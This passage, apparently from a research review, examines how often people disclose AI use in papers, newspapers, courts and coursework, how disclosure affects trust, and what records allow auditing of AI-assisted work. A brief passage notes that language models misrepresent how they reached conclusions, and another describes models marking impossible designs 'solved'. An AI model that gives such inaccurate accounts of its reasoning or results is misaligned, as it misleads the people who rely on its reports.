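Jin and colleagues also list 50 old open problems that authors reported solving with substantial help from AI, along with the systems named in each paper, which makes it possible to measure precision. In the count below, an entry gives a version if it includes a number that identifies the model's generation, as in "GPT-5.5" or "Claude Opus 4.7". Names like "ChatGPT", "Codex" and "Gemini Deep Think" count only as products.

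| What the entry gives | Entries |
|---|---|
| A version for every system it names | 24 |
| A version for some systems but not others | 10 |
| Only the name of a product or agent | 14 |
| No system at all | 2 |

Of the 50 entries, 34 give at least one version. Some papers contain solutions to more than one problem. If each paper is counted once, 31 of 47 give a version, or about two-thirds.

Even the 24 best entries don't always identify a model. Three give only "ChatGPT 5.6", which could mean GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna. Others name GPT-5.6 Sol, which had two versions in August 2026. One entry includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, though its authors also used closed models.

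The list may understate how precisely the papers name their AI systems, because GPT-5.6 Terra extracted the names and could have missed details. The entry for the unit-distance conjecture is just "OpenAI Chat GPT", but Jin and colleagues' introduction credits the counterexample to an unreleased OpenAI model. On the other hand, authors who solve a famous problem have more reason than most to describe their methods carefully. Jin and colleagues note that "ChatGPT" and "Claude", two of the labels found in the full set of 3,575 papers, could each cover many versions. In their own disclosure, they say they used ChatGPT for editing and Codex for data analysis, but they give no version for either.

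In medical education, some disclosures don't name a product. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* examined 51 statements. ChatGPT appeared in 19 of them and the transcription service Otter.ai in 11, while 4 disclosed AI use without naming any tool.

Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer science researchers, and fewer than half wanted a disclosure to name the model. More of them, 71%, expected a declaration of responsibility, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones contained one. Authors also tended to disclose the uses that readers cared least about. Editing appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR statements, although respondents thought it rarely needed disclosing. Only 2.1% mentioned using AI to generate synthetic data, the task that respondents most wanted to know about, but this may be because far fewer authors used AI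 for that.

A detailed statement can still be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph disclosure in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. In it, the authors describe how a language model improved the grammar and flow, say that it played no part in the ideas or experiments, and take full responsibility for the text. All of that may be true of some of the papers, but authors who copy a description of their own work have probably not thought hard about whether it fits.

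Better rules could improve this only up to a point, because most authors don't have the information. Heaton reports that only 36% of researchers in the Oxford survey kept records of their AI use while they worked. The rest would have to remember the model and the date, perhaps a year later when the paper is ready to submit.

### Newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. The articles came from 1,528 newspapers and appeared online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, so false positives are unlikely to account for much of the total.

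The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 7 disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed AI under certain conditions, and 2 banned it. Most of the newspapers therefore broke no published rule of their own by not disclosing AI use, and their readers could not know what rules, if any, they had.

Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and in 1.7% at larger ones. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, it flagged opinion pieces more than six times as often as news articles. Guest contributors such as politicians and executives wrote many of the flagged pieces, so an editor who enforced a strict policy on staff reporters could still unknowingly publish an AI-written guest column.

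Reporters can also pass on AI text unknowingly, in which case they can't disclose it. One article that Pangram judged to be human-written contained what seemed to be an AI-generated quotation about planting trees at schools. The source had probably sent it to the reporter in that form.

### Canada's Federal Court

The lowest disclosure rate comes from Canada's Federal Court, even though its declaration is mandatory. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that the court had received two declarations by November 2024, almost a year after the rule began. The court then posted videos in which two judges explained the rule. For the whole of 2024, Chief Justice Paul Crampton counted "only three or four" declarations in almost 28,000 filings, or at most about one in 7,000, according to National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using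 AI, we want to know’*.

The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that more than half of the people at a recent immigration law meeting said they used AI. As of May 2025, the court had received four or five declarations in total. Some of those lawyers may have used AI only for tasks that the rule exempts, such as checking grammar. But one of the judges, Alan Diner, explained in his video that a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after checking every case. Many lawyers probably think of that as research and don't expect to have to declare it.

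In June 2025, the court for the first time penalized a lawyer for breaking the rule, ordering him to pay $100. It had discovered the violation only because two of the cases he cited didn't exist (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Chief Justice Crampton threatened larger penalties and contempt proceedings, but in October 2025 he said that declarations were still very rare.

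Most Canadian courts and tribunals have no rule requiring people to disclose AI use. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found no AI policy at 167 of them. By early July 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals had identified fictitious citations in 186 decisions, up from 111 in March.

### Students

At King's Business School in London, Chahna Gonsalves found that 74% of students who had used AI didn't declare it, even though they had to fill in a declaration form. She told QS Insights Magazine that the school introduced the forms around 2023 as an exploratory step, when it didn't know how students were using AI. Loughborough University cites a 2025 survey in which 92% of students used AI in some form, up from 66% the year before.

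In a 2023–24 management course at the London School of Economics, 37 of 219 students (17%) first declared that they had used AI for their assessment. When the teacher repeated the survey, another 55 changed their answer from no to yes, raising the share to 42%. Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu (2025), in *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses*, don't explain why these students changed their answers. Some may have worried about getting caught. Others may have realised that the question covered more than they had thought, since one of the two most common tools was Grammarly, which many students used to check spelling and grammar.

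Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities. Among those who used AI, 67% said they wouldn't use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. The other third didn't rule it out, and students who would ignore a ban are unlikely to declare their AI use accurately.

### Why people don't disclose

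Confusion about the rules is the reason with the most evidence. In the Oxford survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about what to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy. Most of those conferences borrow their policies from four large professional societies, which didn't specify what a disclosure should contain. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, which concerns journals on health professions education, warns that researchers risk their reputations if they disclose in the wrong way. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because the Federal Court's judges gave clear examples of what to declare, and the total had still risen only from two to four or five by the following May.

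In the Oxford survey, 44% of researchers also worried that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an author who discloses an AI translation may reveal to reviewers that English isn't her first language. This could affect many authors, since Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of papers from outside the main English-speaking countries involved AI in 2025, compared with 37% from within them. The Federal Court promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, but it also said that a declaration should prompt the other side to check the citations more carefully, which may discourage lawyers from making one.

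Weak enforcement makes it easier not to disclose AI use. The Canadian lawyer paid only $100, and would have paid nothing if his citations had been real. In practice, the court punished him for the fake citations that exposed his missing declaration, so a careful lawyer who omits the declaration runs almost no risk. Students can reason similarly. A quarter of British undergraduates thought AI-assisted work would go undetected, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025).

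Effort is a weaker explanation for why researchers don't disclose AI use, because a basic disclosure takes one sentence. But it helps explain why so many disclosures are vague or copied, since a precise one requires notes that most researchers never made.

Finally, people may not realize that they have used AI in a way that calls for disclosure. An earlier survey of 777 researchers, which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, found that some hadn't disclosed AI use because it had come to seem normal or because they had themselves judged it appropriate. Someone who accepts a rewritten sentence in a word processor may not remember it when filling in a form about "generative AI".

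Asking people directly seems to help with several of these problems. They learn that the rule applies to them, have to choose deliberately to stay silent, and are reminded of uses they had forgotten. That would fit the high rates at ICLR and EMNLP and the 55 students who changed their answers. De Bie got 33 replies to his emails, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. The main evidence against relying on this comes from King's, where students were asked directly on a form and three-quarters of those who had used AI still didn't say so. Those students were answering the people who would mark their work, which is much riskier than a mathematician answering a polite email from a colleague.

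## Does disclosing AI use raise or lower trust?

In most experiments, people trust a person or news outlet somewhat less after learning that AI helped with the work. A few studies find no change, and one finds higher ratings. The loss of trust seems to depend partly on how much of the work readers think the AI did. Very little research tests whether naming the tool matters, and none of the experiments below varies the date, so there is hardly any direct evidence on how a full AI citation affects trust.

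### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one when someone disclosed using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Other experiments covered emails, job application letters and estimates of tax refunds. The effect appeared among hiring managers and legal analysts as well as students and the general public.

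Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to their own *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, published by EGADE Business School. They attribute the drop to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. People expect a designer or a teacher to put in human effort, and admitting AI use suggests that some of it is missing.

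Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when people disclosed it themselves. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest that being upfront may be the better policy. That advice depends on how likely people are to get caught.

### Labels on news

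Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans an AI-written story about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. They attributed the stories to an invented outlet called Intelligent Press. Readers who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 for those who saw no label. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 2.3. The label didn't change how accurate or fair readers thought the story was.

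Some readers also got a list of links to the articles the AI had drawn on. The label lowered trust mainly among readers who didn't get the list. Sources give a sceptical reader something to check, which a chatbot's name doesn't. The loss of trust was also greatest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of a headline's accuracy and willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label also reduced belief in headlines that people had written.

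The second experiment tested why. Some participants learned what "AI-generated" was supposed to mean before they rated the headlines:

| Definition that participants read | Change in ratings on a six-point scale, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change |
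| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who read no definition reacted much like those who were thinking of full automation. Altay and Gilardi point out that Toff and Simon's label described a fully autonomous system, so a newspaper that used AI only for editing might lose less than 0.4 points.

The wording of a disclosure can also affect credibility. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The 415 participants rated the source about equally credible whichever label they saw, whereas Toff and Simon found a loss of trust in the outlet. One difference is that this experiment used Reuters and an existing company's blog. People who already have an opinion of Reuters may not change it because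 of one label.

A label may also have no effect on what readers end up believing. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy arguments labelled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the arguments were equally persuasive either way, shifting opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average.

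### One line or a full explanation?

In a small laboratory study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found that more detailed labels lowered readers' trust, although extra detail should help if readers assume the worst about a bare label. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and excluded six who hadn't noticed or read a label, even though the instructions told them to. Everyone first read four articles without labels. Roughly half then saw one-line labels, and the rest saw detailed ones that described the AI's tasks, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

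| Measure | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Despite these results, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed labels.

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports a much larger experiment with a different result. Trusting News, an organisation that trains journalists, worked with Toff to show labels to 3,995 Americans. The shortest label said only that the newsroom had used AI. Longer versions added how it had used AI, then that a person had reviewed the result, and finally why it had used AI. Confidence in the newsroom rose as the label gave more information, but it was highest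 among people who saw no label or one saying that the newsroom had used no AI.

The larger study deserves more weight on whether detail helps, because fewer than 20 people in the laboratory study saw the detailed labels, and a few unusually sceptical readers could explain much of the difference. Neither study found that a detailed AI label produced more trust than no label. A one-line label also has a drawback, according to *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), because readers know that AI was used but not how, and may spend effort scanning the text for signs of it.

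Many of Prajod and colleagues' participants suggested a short label that opens to show more. Trusting News tested something similar in a later experiment with 2,008 people. Only 44% noticed labels that appeared on hover, while more than 80% noticed labels at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar. A newsroom could avoid this problem by always showing the short label and hiding only the details.

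### Research papers

One group of readers gave higher ratings when they knew about the AI. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people to rate abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. Most had a background in machine learning, and all had used language models. They rated original abstracts, versions that a model had edited and versions that a model had written from the full paper. About half of the participants knew which kind they were reading. Their average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was:

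| Abstract | Readers who didn't know | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

These readers trusted an abstract more when they knew that a model had edited it. But their trust also rose when they knew that people had written it, so they may simply have felt more comfortable knowing how it was written. Disclosure hardly changed their trust in the fully AI-written abstracts. They were also judging a text, whereas Schilke and Reimann's participants were mostly judging the person or firm that had used AI.

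Some papers now go to AI reviewers as well as human ones. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI systems then reviewed the versions. None rated the papers significantly differently when the authors reported AI help with writing, code or research than when they said they had used no AI.

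Three of the six systems lowered their ratings by 0.11 to 0.48 points on a 10-point scale starting at 0 when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision. All six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything. Even small drops can matter near the cut-off for acceptance. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. Where the agent statement had a significant effect, it led to the rejection of 8 to 18 more of every 100 accepted papers than the reviewer's own inconsistency would have.

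There is less evidence on human reviewers. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They cite an analysis of real reviews in which detected AI text was associated with lower ratings for weak papers but not for strong ones. That analysis concerns text flagged by a detector rather than honest disclosure by an author. They also cite a 2025 study by Reif, Larrick and Soll, in which people judged known AI users to be less competent.

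### Does naming the tool matter?

Leysen and colleagues also tested how product names affected four of the AI reviewers by replacing "generative AI tools" with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in the statement about an AI agent. The table shows how much each version lowered ratings given without a written review, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, could give fractions of a point, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

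| AI reviewer | "Generative AI tools" | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.44 | −0.73 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

In every row, naming ChatGPT lowered ratings more than disclosing AI use without naming a tool, while naming Claude or Gemini often lowered them less. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, and the study compared each version with the no-AI statement, not with the generic one. None of the reviewers was an OpenAI model, and one might treat ChatGPT differently. Still, an author who expected a reviewer like Jev would have a reason to leave out the tool's name, which many journals ask for.

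Readers have shown little interest in the AI system's name. In a study by Prajod and colleagues, only three of the 34 participants asked for details such as the model. Trusting News found that readers wanted to know more about how and why a newsroom had used AI and what people had checked. Neither finding shows how readers would react to a label that named ChatGPT.

There is more evidence about naming the task, but it conflicts. Altay and Gilardi found no significant loss when people knew that AI had only polished or drafted the article, whereas Schilke and Reimann found a loss even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work. This may be because the two studies measured different things. Proofreading has little to do with whether a headline is true, which is mainly what its readers want to know, but someone judging a job applicant may take even AI proofreading as a sign of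 how much effort the applicant makes.

Trust doesn't simply fall further the more the AI wrote, either. In Trusting News' experiments, people trusted a newsroom slightly less when it disclosed using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents. The losses for drafting stories and writing summaries were not statistically significant, and disclosing its use for translation made almost no difference.

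### Trust and warranted trust

A useful disclosure would help readers tell accurate work from inaccurate work, whether it raised or lowered their average level of trust. If a medicine leaflet gives the correct dose, a disclosure that makes a parent doubt it misleads her. It is more dangerous for the disclosure to make her trust an unchecked leaflet because the publisher sounds honest.

Altay and Gilardi's experiments come closer to testing this than most, because half of the headlines in the first experiment were false. Without labels, participants rated the true headlines 1.32 points higher for accuracy than the false ones on the six-point scale. The AI label lowered ratings of both by similar amounts, so it made people a little more sceptical of labelled headlines without helping them spot the false ones.

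Disclosure had a worse result in a Chinese experiment, where labeling posts as AI-written made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people eight posts about food safety and disease, four of them false. GPT-4 had written all eight, and a label saying so appeared on some at random. Lin and Zhang had expected the label to help people tell correct posts from false ones.

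Some readers may think of machines as neutral, which would make a false post seem more credible. Or the label may have made people less sure of their own judgement, pushing all their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The label also said that the content "was detected" as AI-generated, which sounds more like an exposure than a disclosure by the author. Whatever the cause, someone who relied on these labels for health advice would have done worse than someone who ignored them.

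Most of the other experiments can't show whether the trust people lost was warranted. Students are right to trust a professor less for grading essays with an AI system only if the system grades badly, and the 16% drop in trust that Schilke and Reimann found could be warranted or not. The extra source-checking that Prajod and colleagues observed seems more promising, because checking can correct both too much trust and too little, though participants mentioned curiosity about the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. They also saw only the source's headline and its publisher's logo.

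Trusting News found that confidence rose when labels included more information, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the work. Readers can't check whether anyone did, so a careless newsroom could gain as much trust from that statement as a careful one. The social worker in the Cornwall case gave the court a similar assurance about reports that Copilot had partly shaped.

### Why silence pays

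Suppose that disclosing AI use costs an author $d$ points of trust, that exposure by someone else costs $e$ points, and that the chance of exposure is $p$. An author who cares only about being trusted does better by staying silent whenever

$$p \times e < d$$

If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 32 (the second figure is invented), staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance is usually much lower. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers correctly guessed how an abstract was written 35 times out of 98, about as often as expected by chance. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts that a model had written entirely.

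People who don't disclose their AI use don't seem to lose trust through the text itself either. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that when readers didn't know AI had altered the posts, the changes didn't significantly affect how trustworthy the posts seemed on average.

The risk of exposure adds up for someone who often uses AI without disclosing it. If each piece of work has a 2% chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once in 50 pieces is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. A journalist who expects a long career therefore has more reason to disclose than a student with one essay left to submit.

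The incentive to stay silent about AI use affects who succeeds. If ten equally good job applicants all used AI for their cover letters and only three say so, an employer who trusts those three less will probably hire one of the other seven. The employer wanted an honest employee but has favored the applicants who didn't disclose. Later applicants who hear about this have less reason to disclose, and the few who still do look more unusual.

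*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) calls this problem adverse selection. In economist George Akerlof's 1970 example, used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The paper argues that, for similar reasons, voluntary disclosure of AI use won't lead to a workable standard. It recommends that journals require disclosure and that researchers who use AI openly and produce strong work face no penalty.

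Mandatory disclosure can reduce the advantage of staying silent. As Leysen and colleagues note, if every paper disclosed AI use and lost the same number of points, their ranking wouldn't change. But authors could still understate what the AI did. The AI reviewers didn't penalise help with writing, but some penalised work by agents, so an author could protect a paper by reporting an agent's experiments as "assistance". Several of the real ICLR statements that Leysen and colleagues read were vague enough to describe either kind of use.

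They suggest that conferences could collect the statements without showing them to AI reviewers. Authors would then have less to fear from answering honestly, and the organisers would still have the information. But a reviewer who doesn't know that an agent ran the experiments can't use that fact to decide which code or data to examine most closely.

### Does the penalty shrink as AI becomes familiar?

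Schilke and Reimann found that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the loss of trust. A positive attitude towards technology reduced the loss but didn't remove it. They suggest that the loss might be smaller in a workplace where everyone regards AI use as normal, but they didn't test this.

Evidence from Trusting News points the other way on frequent use. In a survey of readers who had seen AI disclosures on real stories, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. More than 40% of those who used AI at least weekly said more likely. But the results for the youngest readers don't fit a simple link between familiarity with AI and trust. People under 55 used AI more than older readers did, yet 31% of those under 35 said they were "much less likely" to trust the story, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over. Readers also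 chose whether to answer the survey, which probably attracted people with strong opinions.

Machine-learning research may already have the shared norms Schilke and Reimann have in mind. In the 160 ICLR statements that Leysen and colleagues read, no authors denied using AI, so an author who discloses AI editing there hardly stands out. That would fit the favourable ratings Akpinar and colleagues found for edited abstracts, but their study had no comparison group from a field where AI use is rare. People who like AI are also more likely to use it and work on it, so their milder reactions don't show that other people's reactions will soften as they get used to it.

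## What record would let someone else audit AI involvement?

Whatever a disclosure does to trust, a reader who doubts AI-assisted work needs evidence to examine. An author can keep that evidence at six levels of detail:

1. The name of the AI system and the date.
2. The snapshot, the settings, and the route to the model, such as an app, a coding tool or an API.
3. The prompts and the full outputs.
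4. The files, web pages and tool results that the model received.
5. Drafts and notes showing what the person kept, changed and checked.
6. A stored copy of an open-weight model, with the code needed to run it again.

### Tracing one false claim

Suppose an analyst at a charity is writing a report on school breakfasts. The charity runs Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on its own server with a web search tool, and she asks it to summarise the research. Her report states that a 2021 trial in Leeds found that free breakfasts raised maths scores by 12%. In fact the trial found a 12% rise in attendance and never measured maths. (The trial and the report are invented.)

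Anyone who reads the trial can see that the claim is false. But the summary covers 39 other studies, and the charity wants to know whether the same cause led to errors in what the summary says about any of those.

A Level 1 record, such as "Gemma 4, 20 October 2026", shows the charity that AI helped and on which day. The charity can't tell from it whether the model invented the result or copied it from somewhere, or whether the analyst garbled it herself.

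**Level 2**, the exact model and its settings, lets the charity look for known faults. The settings also show that web search was on, so a web page might have caused the error. This level is less dependable with a closed model, because its answers can change while the identifier stays the same.

**Level 3.** The transcript contains the sentence about maths scores, so the analyst didn't introduce the error while editing. It also shows that she had asked only about breakfasts and maths, which may have steered the answer. The charity could ask the model where it got the figure, but the reply would be poor evidence. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* notes that language models are known to invent references and misrepresent how they reached a conclusion.

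**Level 4.** The search log shows that the error arose because the tool returned a story in which a local newspaper had confused attendance with maths scores, and the model never opened the trial itself. The charity can now look for other claims based on newspaper stories.

At level 5, the analyst's notes show why she missed the error. She marked the claim as checked after following the link to the newspaper story, which did mention maths. The charity needs to change how its staff check claims as well as how the model searches.

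At **level 6**, the charity has the stored model and can run the prompt 100 times with the newspaper story and 100 times without it. If the false claim appears in most of the first set and none of the second, the story very probably caused it. The charity can also measure how often the model relies on a news report when the original study is available.

If the error had arisen differently, another level might have revealed it:

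| Cause of the false claim | Where the charity could find it |
|---|---|
| The analyst changed "attendance" to "maths scores" | Level 3, by comparing the transcript with the report |
| A web page contained the error | Level 4 |
| The model misread a correct page | Level 4 |
| The model looked nothing up and invented the result | Level 4 |
| The analyst checked the claim against the wrong document | Level 5 |
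| The wording of the prompt steered the model | Level 3 suggests it, and level 6 can test it |

Authors can describe some of this record in prose. *Cohen-Lenstra heuristics and vanishing of zeta functions for superelliptic curves* (2026), a number theory paper, reports that AI wrote the first versions of four specific lemmas and that the author then edited the arguments thoroughly. A referee with little time would know to start with those lemmas. Comparing the AI drafts with the final text would also show how thorough the editing was.

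Even careful records often have gaps. The materials for *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems as personal assistants, include the exact system instruction for every configuration and a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and matching hashes show that the instruction stayed the same. But the authors didn't archive the complete requests from their first run, and nobody can reconstruct a missing request from a hash.

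Level 6 also has gaps. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded an open-weight model, and to store a copy if they can, because its developer may update or withdraw it. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), which tests how models handle numbers in different formats, gives hashes for the weight files, but one of its models comes in several files and the hash covers only one, as the authors point out. Regenerating identical text also requires the same serving software, settings and type of GPU.

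### Why saved answers often do more than a rerun

In a study that uses a model's answers as data, the model generates the answers, and then the researchers grade and count them. Perhaps nobody can generate exactly the same answers again, but if the researchers save every answer, anyone with the files can repeat the grading and counting and get the same numbers.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether 12 models would reject physically impossible engineering designs, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. They didn't record dated model versions for their 4,860 calls, so another team couldn't be sure of testing the same models. But they kept every reply, and their code regenerates every number in the paper without calling a model. They plan to make both the replies and the code public.

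In the main test, three of the models labelled 74 impossible designs "solved", but 27 of those replies also stated that the load or speed was above the limit, or gave a limit below the design's load or speed. The scores alone would not have shown this. Yang and Wang sorted the replies with an automatic rule, then had another model classify a sample of 94 without seeing the rule's labels. The model agreed with the rule on 83. For replies that stated the problem outright, it agreed on 32 of 38, just short of the 85% they had required in advance. A reader who doubts the classification could settle the disputed cases by reading the replies.

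Their logs also exposed a flaw in the experiment. Yang and Wang had meant the models to work without tools, but they couldn't turn off the built-in tools in Google's command-line program, and some Gemini calls used them. They could identify those calls only from the logs. In a follow-up experiment, they counted those calls as unanswered and found that the main comparison didn't change.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, asked four models to propose scientific experiments and had a fifth compare 1,200 pairs of proposals. The judge saw each pair in both orders, because AI judges can favour an answer based on its position. An internal audit found that 65 of the reversed pairs hadn't been reversed. The team had the judge redo them before the analysis and recorded the correction in the project's files.

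The project archives all raw responses, and its analysis runs only on those saved files. This let a second AI judge compare the same proposals, and it ranked the four models in the same order as the first. If the team had generated new proposals for the second judge, a different ranking could have come from either the judge or the proposals. The team gives much less detail about how it used AI to write the paper. It says it used "AI assistants" to polish text, draft figures and check literature, but doesn't name them.

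Saved replies can also be much cheaper to use than a rerun. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes every model reply in a 19.9-megabyte file, so anyone can reproduce all its numbers offline for free. A live rerun would cost about $139 and produce different replies. Reruns are still worthwhile, and *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) distinguishes using its saved outputs to reproduce its numbers from running the procedure again to test whether it gives comparable results on the models available now.

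An archive should include failed requests as well as responses. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study of models playing survey respondents, logged 30,421 requests and 30,397 responses in its later phases. The paper attributes the 24 missing responses to failures at the provider. A reader given only the responses would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing.

Some authors release their scores but not the answers they scored. The companion files for *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how models follow advice, let readers repeat the calculations but not check whether the researchers labelled the answers correctly. An auditor would often expect to find mistakes in that labelling.

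### What a closed model can be used to show

Even a perfect archive records only what a system did on certain occasions. Michaelov and colleagues set out which research aims need access to the model itself:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
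| Measuring how a model behaves | Only in principle, with stable versions | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the service around it | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if the provider also releases information it now restricts | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, though training data or code may also be necessary |

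The restricted information includes the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If a model diagnoses a patient with measles, a doctor would want to know whether it gave measles a probability of 95% or 40%. Asking the model for this probability doesn't solve the problem, because the number it writes may not match the one it computed.

The two aims in the table that a closed model can fully serve are showing that a system once did something and producing a solution that someone can verify. A saved reply is enough for the first. The second needs even less, since a reader can check the solution without knowing where it came from. The easier a result is to check directly, the less a reader needs to know about its provenance to judge whether it is true.

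### When anyone can check the result

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about finite groups attached to certain number systems. The proof shows that one part of these groups, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields. Guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, a team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4. Outsiders can't use that model, so they can't rerun the work even if DeepMind publishes every prompt.

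DeepMind translated the main theorems of the paper and a companion paper into Lean 4, a proof assistant, which checked every logical step, so an auditor doesn't need to rerun the AI system to know that the theorems are true. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the Lean files weren't yet public on 3 December, so outsiders could read the proofs but couldn't repeat the computer check. Those files would be far more useful to an auditor than the model's name or the prompts.

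*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) includes a list headed "What does not depend on trusting the AI". Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the paper's Lean files and most of its text. Two separate programs checked the proofs of two theorems, so a person only needs to read the formal statements and confirm that they mean what the paper claims. *Accumulation points and small values of the group-theoretical Gauss function* (2026) uses Lean "to make the results independent of this process", meaning the use of AI, and recomputes the numbers with a separate program.

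The hard part of auditing a formal proof can be reading its statements. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow, which came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Critics disputed whether the formal statement accurately expressed the informal one. A computer check also verifies only that a result follows from its assumptions. *Coprime pairs with equal sum of divisors, assuming smooth shifted primes* (2026) makes clear that its Lean proof doesn't verify the hypothesis about smooth shifted primes, or the argument of an AI-generated preprint that another of the paper's theorems relies on.

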